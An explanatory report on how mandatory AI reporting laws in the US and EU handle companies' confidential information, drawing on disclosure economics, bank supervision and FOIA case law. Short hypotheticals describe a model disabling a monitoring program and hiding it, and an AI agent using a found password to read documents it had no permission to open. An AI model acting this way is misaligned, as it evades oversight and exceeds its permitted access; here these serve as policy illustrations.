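# Protecting confidential business information in mandatory AI reporting to governments

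## What must AI companies report to governments, and which parts do they want kept secret?

Mandatory AI reporting means that companies building the most capable AI models must by law give governments information about them, such as how much computing power went into training, what the company's tests for dangerous abilities found, and what has gone wrong since. In the United States, this duty began with an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws, but there is still no federal statute. The European Union's AI Act imposes related duties across its member countries. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer who discovers alarming behavior in testing in the United States may have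 no clear obligation to make it public, unless the behavior involves a data breach, harms investors or consumers, or falls under a rule for a particular industry.

Governments want some of the information that companies most want to keep secret. A developer that has spent years learning how to train a strong model loses part of its lead if a rival learns its methods. Governments therefore promise to keep some reports secret and let companies black out parts of others. There is little direct evidence on whether these protections lead to better reports, partly because the laws are so new. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Most of what researchers know about companies and secrecy comes from older kinds of reporting, such as securities filings and drug approvals.

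Disclosure matters especially under the state laws because these laws rely on companies, and officials can check only the information they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims.

### The terms

Confidential business information is commercial or technical information, such as a model's planned launch date, that a company keeps private and that a government agency agrees or is legally required not to publish. Trade secrets are a narrower category of information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The exact mix of data and rewards used to train a model to write software would qualify if the developer limits who can see it. The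 original New York State Senate bill defined "trade secret" to include financial and business information as well as scientific and engineering information. Neither the 2026 text that replaced it nor California's law defines the term.

Public disclosure is information that a company must publish. Regulator-only disclosure goes to a government body and is not meant for the public or competitors. Lawmakers can change a requirement from one to the other while drafting a bill. An early version of California's bill would have made companies publish risk assessments of models that they use only internally. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, lawmakers later replaced that requirement with one to send confidential summaries to the state.

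Disclosure quality means how complete, specific, accurate and timely a report is. Suppose a model working on its developer's own software switches off a monitoring program and hides the change. If the same thing had happened two weeks earlier, a complete report would include that. A specific report would identify the monitor and the steps the model took, rather than just refer to "unexpected behavior." An accurate report would not state that staff noticed within an hour if they took a day. A timely report would arrive while officials could still act on it.

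Speed and completeness can conflict. A company with three days to report knows less than one with fifteen, so California and New York both let developers amend a first report. The laws are also stricter about accuracy than about detail. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a report can be true and still too vague to be useful.

### Who reports what

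| Regime | Who reports | What | To whom | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded) | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; owners of very large computing clusters | Training activities, protection of model weights, safety-test results; cluster size and location | Commerce Department | No |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and model reports; incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | Public website; Office of Emergency Services | Framework and model reports only |
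| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Public website; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework and model reports only |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Public website; state emergency agency and Attorney General | Framework, model reports, audit summary and redacted audit |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for those posing "systemic risk" | Technical documentation, training-data summary, serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | Training-data summary only |
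| US voluntary framework of 2026 | Developers of "covered frontier models" that choose to take part | Access to the model before release | Federal agencies | No |

The threshold of 10^26 operations measures the total arithmetic used to train a model. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois adopted the threshold from the 2023 order. California and New York use it too. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold.

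The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report only four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same list. Under the first item alone, a developer would not have to report a theft of weights that hurt nobody. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, a difference that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls considerable.

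Everything in the table's last row is formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. The administration finalized the details in August but had still not released them in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

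Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to a small group. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, and this sequence does not prove that officials meant to warn other companies through their treatment of one. Still, any developer thinking of declining would have noticed these events, so the framework belongs with the compulsory regimes.

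### What each item would give away

Seven kinds of information come up in these regimes or in the questions officials are likely to ask. The uses described below are possibilities inferred from how developers build and run models, not documented cases of abuse.

A regulator needs to know how much computation went into training a model in order to tell whether the law applies, but a rival can use the same figure to estimate the training budget. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in 2024 training clusters, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

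A rival can also combine the computation figure with other figures to work out what a company has not disclosed. Training a language model of the standard design takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A rival who knows that a model has 10^12 parameters and took 10^26 operations to train can therefore calculate that it trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The computation figure is of little use to an attacker, but the location of the cluster, which the 2023 order also covered, would be useful to a saboteur.

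A model's architecture is its internal design. California and New York do not ask companies to report it, but the federal framework might, since the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns participants of possible "probing questions" about architecture, training data and test results. A rival could copy a design that halves running costs without repeating the failed experiments that led to it. An attacker could build a similar model and practice attacks on it. Regulators have a narrower reason to want this information. Some designs work through a problem in readable text and others in strings of numbers, which a monitor that reads text cannot check.

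Data sources matter commercially because good data is scarce. A competitor who learned which archives had helped most could license the same ones or outbid the company for them. An attacker could plant misleading text on a website the developer is known to collect from. A regulator could look for dangerous biological data, or for personal and copyrighted material that the company had no right to use. Lawmakers already require partial disclosure. The EU requires a public summary of training content, and an older California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their data.

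A description of how a company secures its model weights is much more useful to a thief than to an honest competitor. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them effectively has the model. A detailed account of the security measures shows an intruder where to attack, but a regulator cannot judge the risk of theft from a promise of "industry-standard protections". The state laws require large developers to publish a description of their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, so the public version will almost certainly be general.

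An incident report in California needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials could use even that to warn other developers whose models share the fault. If the report leaked before the fault was fixed, an attacker could try to exploit it, and a competitor could quote the report to customers.

Information about internal use is sensitive mainly because of timing. Developers run new models inside the company before release, often to write code or do research, so a state official who reads a summary of the risks learns about a strong system that the public has not seen. A rival who read it would learn that the system exists, roughly how good it is and perhaps when it will go on sale, and a spy would learn that it is worth breaking in now. California, New York and Illinois receive this report in confidence,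 normally every three months.

The three interests conflict most directly over tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network 15 percent of the time in a developer's usual test. An engineer then improves the test by giving the model a particular set of tools, letting it keep notes between attempts and training it briefly on solved examples. The success rate rises to 60 percent.

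For a regulator, the method matters more than either number, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether a low score on the next model reflects weak ability or a weak test. A rival would also want the method, since tools and notes that make a model a better hacker in a test are likely to make it a better programmer in a product. A criminal would use it as instructions. Removing the method from the report protects the company against both but leaves the regulator with a score it cannot check.

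California's law mostly avoids this problem by not requiring companies to disclose sensitive details. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists testing disclosure requirements among the provisions of an earlier, vetoed bill that lawmakers left out of the law. Companies can therefore keep their most valuable details secret, but some of the most useful information also goes unreported.

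### Three ways for a secret to get out

Companies' fears about reporting come down to three separate events, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

In a lawful release, someone with legal authority passes the information on. The U.S. Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption applies, and states have similar laws. California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from theirs. But California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services may still send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets.

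Records requests can also have uneven results. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the 2026 federal framework and received 132 pages, as Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Officials later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. These were government documents, not company reports, but a company whose test results are in federal files would face the same uncertainty about what a request might disclose.

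Confidential reports can also get out without any official decision to release them. An official might pass a document to a journalist, a clerk might post the unredacted version by mistake, or a foreign intelligence service might break into the agency's computers. The Congressional Research Service raises the risk of a break-in under the 2026 order, because sensitive details of several companies' models could end up in the same federal systems. An exemption from public-records law does not stop an intruder, but access controls might. California requires its emergency office to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect the reports from unauthorized access.

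The third worry is that officials and outside evaluators will learn something in their work and then take a job with a competitor. Even without taking any documents, an evaluator who has seen one company's testing method will still know it at the next company, and may use it without noticing. The federal order lists "insider-risk" among the protections for models that companies submit, separately from confidentiality and cybersecurity.

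The field is small enough that people routinely move between policy work, government and AI companies. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them took confidential information with them, and their report is a work of public policy. But Illinois will need auditors with demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Many people with that expertise probably gained it at one of the companies or will be offered a job there.

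## Why might a company that fears exposure report less, or report worse?

A company that expects its secrets to leak has a reason to report fewer of them, but withholding them can also hurt it. Economists have modeled this choice since the early 1980s. Most of their work concerns what companies voluntarily tell investors, so it needs some changes to apply to reports required by law.

### When silence looks like bad news

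In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies will reveal even bad news when no law requires it. Suppose companies are worth between $0 and $1 billion, with every value equally likely, and only a company's managers know its value. They can prove the figure to investors or keep quiet, but they cannot fake it. If no company discloses its value, investors will pay the average, $500 million, so any company worth more than that gains by disclosing. The remaining companies are then worth $250 million on average, so those worth more than that disclose too, and this continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford University course, proves that no other outcome is stable under these assumptions.

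Many people don't treat silence as bad news. If they did, governments would hardly need to make AI developers report, because everybody would assume that a developer that published no results on hacking had terrible ones. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart that shows low lifetime costs for one particular furnace. A buyer who treated silence as bad news would wonder about the costs that are not on the chart. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which volunteers played a simple disclosure game. Players with private information revealed it when it was good and hid it when it was bad, and many of the receivers were too trusting when nothing was disclosed, at least without repeated feedback.

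Unraveling also fails when outsiders do not know whether a company has any news, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all companies have no result and cannot prove it. By the formula in Smith's slides, a company that does have a result then keeps quiet whenever its value is below about 0.41, because investors cannot tell it from a company with nothing to report. If only one company in ten lacks a result, the threshold falls to about 0.24. AI testing fits this description well, since outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run.

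Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model bears most directly on secrets. In it, disclosure has a cost, c. This might be a proprietary cost, which is the loss a company suffers when competitors learn what it has disclosed. A company worth x that discloses ends up with x − c, while one that stays quiet gets the average value of all the quiet companies. If companies worth less than some threshold T stay quiet, their average value is T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

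With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the least valuable 20 percent of companies stay silent. A company worth 0.15 would keep only 0.05 by disclosing but gets 0.1 by staying silent. A company worth 0.3 keeps 0.2 by disclosing, so it discloses. A cost of 0.25 silences half of all companies, and at 0.5 none disclose. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) reports Verrecchia's later finding that precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure because withholding it does a company more harm. Tests of dangerous abilities in AI are often imprecise, which would make silence about them less harmful to the company.

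### When the leaders keep quiet

In Verrecchia's model, the cost of disclosure is the same for every company, so the companies that keep quiet are the worst ones. Smith notes that economists commonly object to this assumption. Among AI developers, the cost probably rises with the quality of the work, since the leader has the most to lose. If so, the best developers may disclose the least.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes how a laboratory decides whether to warn the public after finding solid evidence that its AI model has a dangerous ability. A warning lets others protect themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software, which lowers the risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. But dangerous findings come more often from advanced projects, so a rival who reads the warning may guess that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.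 Laboratories with a valuable lead lose more when this happens, so they withhold warnings more often.

In Ding's worked example, 28 percent of the less advanced laboratories that find a danger publish a warning, compared with 18 percent of the advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of the warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel that lets a laboratory tell the people who need to act without the rival finding out. Reporting rises to 33 percent among the less advanced laboratories and 31 percent among the advanced, and the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. The rival reacts less often because advanced laboratories can now avoid going public. If it reacted often, they would all report in confidence, and the remaining public warnings would come from the less advanced laboratories, which are not worth chasing. With the channel, the reduction in accident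 risk is more than six times as large as without it.

This is the clearest theoretical case for regulator-only disclosure in AI, but Ding's figures are illustrative, and the confidential channel in the example never leaks. The result also depends on the rival still being able to catch up. If it had no hope of doing so, news of the leader's progress would discourage it.

Real rivals do react to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. It is harder to establish whether rivals react to safety warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access program, but Ding points out that public records cannot show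 whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Disclosing a routine figure might set off the same race as a warning. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that if a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal work, competitors might feel compelled to automate their own research faster.

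### Weighing exposure against the penalty

Once the law requires a report, a company can no longer openly decline to speak. It can still leave things out. A company that cares only about money would report in full when

(chance of exposure × loss from exposure) ≤ (chance that someone catches an omission × penalty)

The chance of exposure here is only the chance that filing the report adds, because a secret can also leak from the company itself.

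In a hypothetical case, a developer has a training method worth $500 million as long as rivals do not know it, and a complete report would reveal it to officials. The developer believes there is a 1 percent chance that the report gets out. If it omits the method, there is a 10 percent chance that officials notice and fine it $1 million. The expected cost is $5 million for full reporting and $100,000 for omission, so the developer omits the method. Better inspection alone would not change this, because the developer would pay only $1 million even if it were certain to be caught. To make the expected costs equal, officials would have to raise the fine to $50 million or cut the chance of exposure to 0.02 percent.

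No one has measured either probability for AI reports. The nearest evidence on detection comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, 2023) studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse brought its clients unusual scrutiny and exposed existing frauds. They estimate that only a third of frauds come to light in normal times. At that rate, the fine in the example would still have to be $15 million. An omission from a confidential report is probably harder to catch than a fraud on investors, because fewer people read the report.

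A company can also make the calculation separately for each item. If a leak of the same developer's total computing power would cost it $2 million, a 1 percent chance of exposure is an expected loss of $20,000, well under the $100,000 it expects to pay for leaving the figure out. It would therefore report the computing power accurately and omit the method. Officials could receive a report that left out only the valuable information.

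The inequality leaves out several things that matter to real companies, and most of them favor honesty. Knowingly lying to a US federal agency is a crime, and the state AI laws have their own bans on false statements. An executive who signs a false report may face prosecution personally, while most of the benefit of the secret goes to shareholders, so few executives would risk prison for an expected saving of $5 million.

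Reputational damage may deter companies less than people expect. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. Investors did not seem to expect customers to leave. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, used newer data and again found no significant reputational loss on average, probably because pollution mostly hurts people who are not the company's customers. An incomplete safety report also misleads officials before it hurts any buyer, but AI developers sell to banks and government agencies, which may care more about candor than the average customer.

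Employees are a more serious threat to a company that hides things, because an engineer who ran a test knows whether the report mentions it. Employees uncovered 19 percent of the frauds examined in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), more than auditors did.

Companies also report to the same regulators repeatedly. A developer that leaves something out of its March report to California has to leave it out of the June report too, or explain the change, and officials who catch one omission will be suspicious of every later report. But repeated reporting can also make a company more secretive, because after a single leak it will think everything it files later is more likely to be exposed.

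Companies may also fear exposure to people other than competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer might hesitate to reveal that its internal models work with little human oversight because this could attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. Developers can keep the details from the public by publishing only summaries, but Charnock and colleagues concede that regulators may still find the practices concerning, a risk that keeping the report from competitors does not address.

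### How a true report becomes useless

Besides disclosing everything or plainly omitting information, a company can file a report that contains nothing false but tells officials little. When lying is risky and candor could hurt its business, this is often the option that harms the company least.

Suppose a rule requires developers to report any case in which a model gets around the limits on its access. A company's AI agent finds an employee's password in a shared file and uses it for nine hours to read documents it had no permission to open. If the company feared exposure, it could write that it "identified and resolved an access-control issue affecting an internal tool." This is true, but an official would probably think somebody had corrected a wrong setting. Managers also avoid specifics with investors. Smith cites research by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina on investor calls, in which managers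 sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts, locations and times. The researchers attributed the refusals to a wish to protect proprietary information.

The company's lawyers might instead read the definition narrowly. They could argue that the agent never got around a limit, because the password worked as designed, or that the session was part of an experiment. The second argument resembles California's exception for tests designed to provoke deception. A narrow reading can be honest, because definitions of AI incidents are new and engineers disagree about how to apply them. But a company with a secret to protect has a reason to prefer a reading that lets it file nothing.

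A company can protect information that loses value with time by reporting it late. A launch date, for example, is useful to a rival two months ahead but not the day after the launch. If the reporting deadline runs from the company's decision that an event qualifies, the company can delay its report by taking a long time to decide. By then, officials may have lost the chance to warn other developers whose agents can read the same kind of file.

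The company could also report by telephone. A call is fast and lets officials ask questions, so they may learn more than they would from a form. The company may prefer a call because it leaves no document that could be stolen or released through a public-records request, but this also leaves the official's successor with nothing to check against a later account. Alternatively, the company could bury the incident in a long written report. If the full details appear on page 1,140 of an appendix of system logs, the company can later point to them, but a small office is unlikely to find them.

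The most damaging response is to create less information to report. Engineers who expect officials to see their notes may stop taking them, or discuss the incident only in person, which also deprives the company's own safety staff of the record. Companies may also skip some tests. Ding warns that mandatory rules may change which evaluations companies run, making it hard for officials to tell whether reporting has improved or companies are looking for different things. A developer that has not tested for an ability can truthfully report that it has no evidence of it, and for the reason Dye gives, outsiders find it hard to hold this against the company.

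### The case against confidentiality

Officials may get better reports if they promise secrecy, but secrecy also keeps those reports from many of the people who would notice problems in them.

One argument for keeping reports open to outsiders is that people with no official duty to find wrongdoing often uncover it. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, uncovered 6 percent, auditors and the media 14 percent each, and industry regulators 16 percent. Before the United States tightened its corporate-fraud law in 2002, people whose official job was to find fraud uncovered only 35 percent of the cases. Many of the others, such as journalists, could compare what a company had published with what they knew or could find out, which they cannot do with a confidential report.

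Suppose, again with invented figures, that the fine in the earlier example is $60 million and the company's report is public except for redacted (blacked-out) passages. The $500 million secret still has a 1 percent chance of getting out, and somebody still has a 10 percent chance of noticing an omission. Full reporting has an expected cost of $5 million and omission $6 million, so the company reports in full. Now officials agree to keep the entire document secret. The chance of exposure halves, which cuts the expected cost of full reporting to $2.5 million. But because only a few officials read the report, the chance that anyone notices an omission falls to 2 percent. Omission now has an expected cost of $1.2 million, so the company leaves the secret out. Under this inequality, confidentiality encourages full reporting only if it cuts the chance of exposure by a larger proportion than the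 chance of detection.

Secrecy also encourages companies to overclaim, meaning to mark information as confidential when it does not meet the legal test. A company loses nothing by marking too much unless somebody challenges it, and a challenge takes up an official's time. A cautious lawyer will therefore mark everything, including a fault that other developers urgently need to know about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers often know things outsiders don't, such as what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how models performed in internal tests. Only some of this is proprietary. If all of it went to one government office under a blanket promise of secrecy, the few people in that office would have to understand it without help from independent researchers.

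Supervisors can also be wrong or slow. *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, if more information about its positions and uninsured deposits had been public. Nobody can prove this, but publication would at least have given others a chance to notice what supervisors did not act on.

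Smith observes that disclosure may benefit others when its cost to the company is proprietary. For example, a rival that learns a cheaper way to train models can pass the savings on to customers. This argument is strong for business secrets but fails for instructions that would help a criminal.

### What banks tell their supervisors

Economists have argued over the same trade-off in bank supervision, where confidentiality is much older. American supervisors examine most banks at least once a year and rate them from one (best) to five on six measures, including capital, management and earnings. The law keeps the results secret, and a bank cannot publish its own report without the supervisor's permission. Banking officials say this secrecy is needed for banks to be frank. Andrew Hove, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told Congress in 1999 that banks needed to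 know their information would stay in the strictest confidence (Berlin, 2015, *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*).

Prescott's *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) gives the argument a formal basis. A supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank and relies partly on what the bank provides. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain that a troubled bank that admits its problems privately has to deal only with the supervisor. If the supervisor publishes the information, the bank also faces the market's reaction. Healthy banks lose nothing by publication, but a weak bank may withhold information when the supervisor most needs it.

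Prescott also argues that supervisors must stop banks from publishing their own results. Otherwise strong banks would advertise their ratings, the market would think worse of the rest, and nearly all the results would come out through the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom described. An AI developer that did well in a confidential government test would have the same temptation to publish, and rivals that stayed silent would look worse.

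Prescott and Slivinski support making some examination results public. In 2009 supervisors tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a continued severe economic shock, and published the results. Prescott and Slivinski agree with that decision because the test was meant to restore investors' confidence, which a secret result could not do. Similarly, confidentiality is easier to defend for an AI company's early warning to officials than for a report meant to reassure the public.

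*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) makes the main objection to Prescott. It argues that he gives no weight to the discipline that publicity might impose on banks. It also argues that banks in his model have reasons to deceive supervisors even under secrecy, so the government must punish dishonesty anyway. The post proposes publishing the ratings and raising the penalties for dishonesty.

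Berlin explains why that may be difficult. A supervisor who wants a healthy banking system may not want to ruin a bank with a penalty for a misleading answer. Without heavy penalties, a weak bank will admit its condition only if it expects some leniency, so in Berlin's model the supervisor sometimes lets such a bank carry on without raising the extra capital it needs. Investors can see what supervisors do even when they cannot see why, so they charge banks more to borrow, which further discourages honesty. If supervisors could impose very large penalties, they would not need to be lenient, and in the model secrecy would always be the better policy. The blog reaches the opposite conclusion from the same premise because it counts market discipline as a benefit of publication.

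The supervisor must be more lenient when it detects fewer lies. Suppose banks that claim to be healthy have to raise capital only if an examination contradicts them. If examinations expose 90 percent of false claims, a weak bank will confess only if doing so gives it at least a 10 percent chance of escaping the requirement. If they expose 60 percent, it needs at least a 40 percent chance. Berlin therefore finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the supervisor's methods are inaccurate.

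Bank supervisors have good ways to check what banks tell them. Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), slides from a conference that a bank trade group co-hosted, summarizes research showing that examiners add information beyond what the public has, and that they add more when they work on site. Officials under the state AI laws, by contrast, mostly read what developers send them.

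AI developers already want something like the leniency in Berlin's model. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors, which protect a company from liability for what it reports, and thought that without them companies might have strong reasons to suppress what they know. The banks in Berlin's model fear investors and have no training methods for a rival to steal, so the model leaves out part of the value of secrecy to an AI developer. But it suggests how much leniency officials might have to offer. Suppose a state office could expose a false report only one time in five, and never acted against a developer whose clean report it could not disprove. A developer would then admit a problem only if its chance of leniency were at least four in five.

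## What does the law promise a company that hands over its secrets?

To estimate its chance of exposure, a company first needs to know what an agency may lawfully do with its report. In the United States, that depends on several statutes and a line of court decisions about pesticides, nuclear plants and food stamps. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report to the Commerce Department, and one developer filed 60 pages. The report gives the computing power used to build a new model and covers two of the earlier examples, the improved hacking test (including its method) and the AI agent that used an employee's password.

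### In the official's hands

The Trade Secrets Act applies as soon as the report arrives. This 1948 criminal statute forbids federal employees to disclose business information they learn on the job unless a law authorizes them to. An employee who breaks the law faces up to a year in prison and loses the job. The Act covers far more than trade secrets, including processes, operations, "style of work" and profits, so most of the report's 60 pages probably qualify.

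The threat is weaker than it sounds, because prosecutors almost never use the Act and a company cannot sue under it. The Act also allows disclosures that are authorized by law. These include anything FOIA requires an agency to release, and sometimes additional information released under a regulation, if Congress gave the agency the power to authorize that release.

### When a journalist asks for the report

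Now a journalist files a FOIA request for the 60 pages. The agency has 20 working days to answer, though it often takes longer. Under FOIA's Exemption 3, officials first check whether another statute keeps the record secret, as one does for tax returns. The Defense Production Act, under which the Commerce Department demanded AI reports in 2024, has a secrecy clause, and California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. Statutes like these give the most dependable protection, because a judge only has to decide whether the record is of the kind the statute describes, and nobody has to prove that release would hurt the company. Since 2009, Congress has had to cite Exemption 3 in any new statute meant to work this way.

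Without such a statute, the developer depends on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information" that the government obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". A company counts as a person. Courts read "trade secret" narrowly here, as a valuable plan, formula, process or device for making goods. The testing method might fit that definition, since it could also improve a product. The computing figure is commercial information, so the exemption covers it if it is confidential.

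The password incident is harder to classify. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that decides many FOIA cases, held that information is not commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. That case concerned the companies that supplied a drug for federal executions. Releasing an account of a misbehaving agent could drive away the developer's customers, but the developer would have to show that the account itself describes how the company does business.

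Exemption 4 also protects only information that the government obtains from someone else. After the 2008 financial crisis, Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve which banks had borrowed from its emergency programs. The Fed refused, and in 2010 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Fed's records of its own loans did not come from a person outside the government. If Commerce Department staff ran their own hacking test on the model, Exemption 4 might not cover the score, except where it revealed something the developer had told them.

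Even when part of a document qualifies, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. The journalist might get the date and outline of the incident with the testing method blacked out.

A developer can object before an agency releases its confidential commercial information. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to notify a company when someone requests such information and they are considering releasing it. An agency that overrules the company's objection must explain why in writing and give a release date, which leaves the company a short time to go to court.

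A company's right to sue to block disclosure comes from *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, a defense contractor, had filed reports on its hiring of women and minorities and sued to stop the government from releasing them. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so Chrysler could not sue under FOIA. It could instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, and argue that release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, so an agency usually may not release information that fits the exemption.

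In a reverse-FOIA suit, the judge normally reviews only the agency's reasons and the file it had when it decided, so a company that objected in general terms is at a disadvantage. If the agency instead withholds the records, the journalist can sue, and the company then relies on government lawyers to defend its secrets. Those lawyers may give up while the company still wants to fight, as happened in the case that now governs Exemption 4.

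### How courts decide what is confidential

FOIA does not define "confidential", and courts have changed how they interpret it. In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the financial records of companies that ran businesses in national parks. The D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the company's competitive position.

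This rule favored companies that could prove harm, which in practice meant sworn statements from executives and economists about what rivals would do. It also gave little weight to the concern that disclosure would discourage reporting. The judges reasoned that the park businesses had to hand over their accounts anyway, so they would presumably keep doing so even if the accounts were published. They were right that the reports would still arrive, but they overlooked how publication might affect the contents. Later decisions accepted that it could make compulsory information less reliable.

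The D.C. Circuit changed the rule in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a dispute about safety reports much like the ones AI laws now ask for. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, power companies set up an institute to study things that went wrong at their plants. The institute gave its reports to the Commission voluntarily, on condition that it not release them, and an activist group asked for copies. The court held, by seven votes to four, that information given voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The court kept the *National Parks* test, which required proof of harm, for information that companies had to provide.

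*Critical Mass* therefore gave stronger protection to companies that handed over information before anyone ordered them to, so an agency that wanted candor had a reason to ask rather than demand. Opponents objected that agencies and industries could keep records from the public by labeling as voluntary what the agency had the power to demand. The majority replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that opens the most records. Whether information counted as voluntary could also depend on a technicality. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that airbag data had been submitted voluntarily, even though the highway safety agency had demanded it, because the agency had skipped a step needed to make the demand enforceable.

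Under this rule, a developer that let officials test its model under the voluntary federal framework of 2026 would have had better protection than one required by statute to send the same results. The Supreme Court removed that difference in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in from food stamps. The trial judge ordered the department to release the figures after finding that this would not cause stores substantial competitive harm. The department did not appeal, so a grocery trade association intervened and appealed instead.

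The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of substantial harm because it appears nowhere in FOIA's text. The Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential" and held that the exemption applies at least when information is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Three justices, led by Stephen Breyer, would have kept a milder requirement that release cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

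The new test favors companies that keep information private. If a developer has never told outsiders about its testing method, the method is almost certainly protected. If it published the hacking score of each of its last three models, it will struggle to show that it customarily keeps such scores private. A cautious lawyer might advise it to stop publishing them. Many AI developers now share information voluntarily, and the test discourages this, though nobody has measured whether they have stopped publishing as a result.

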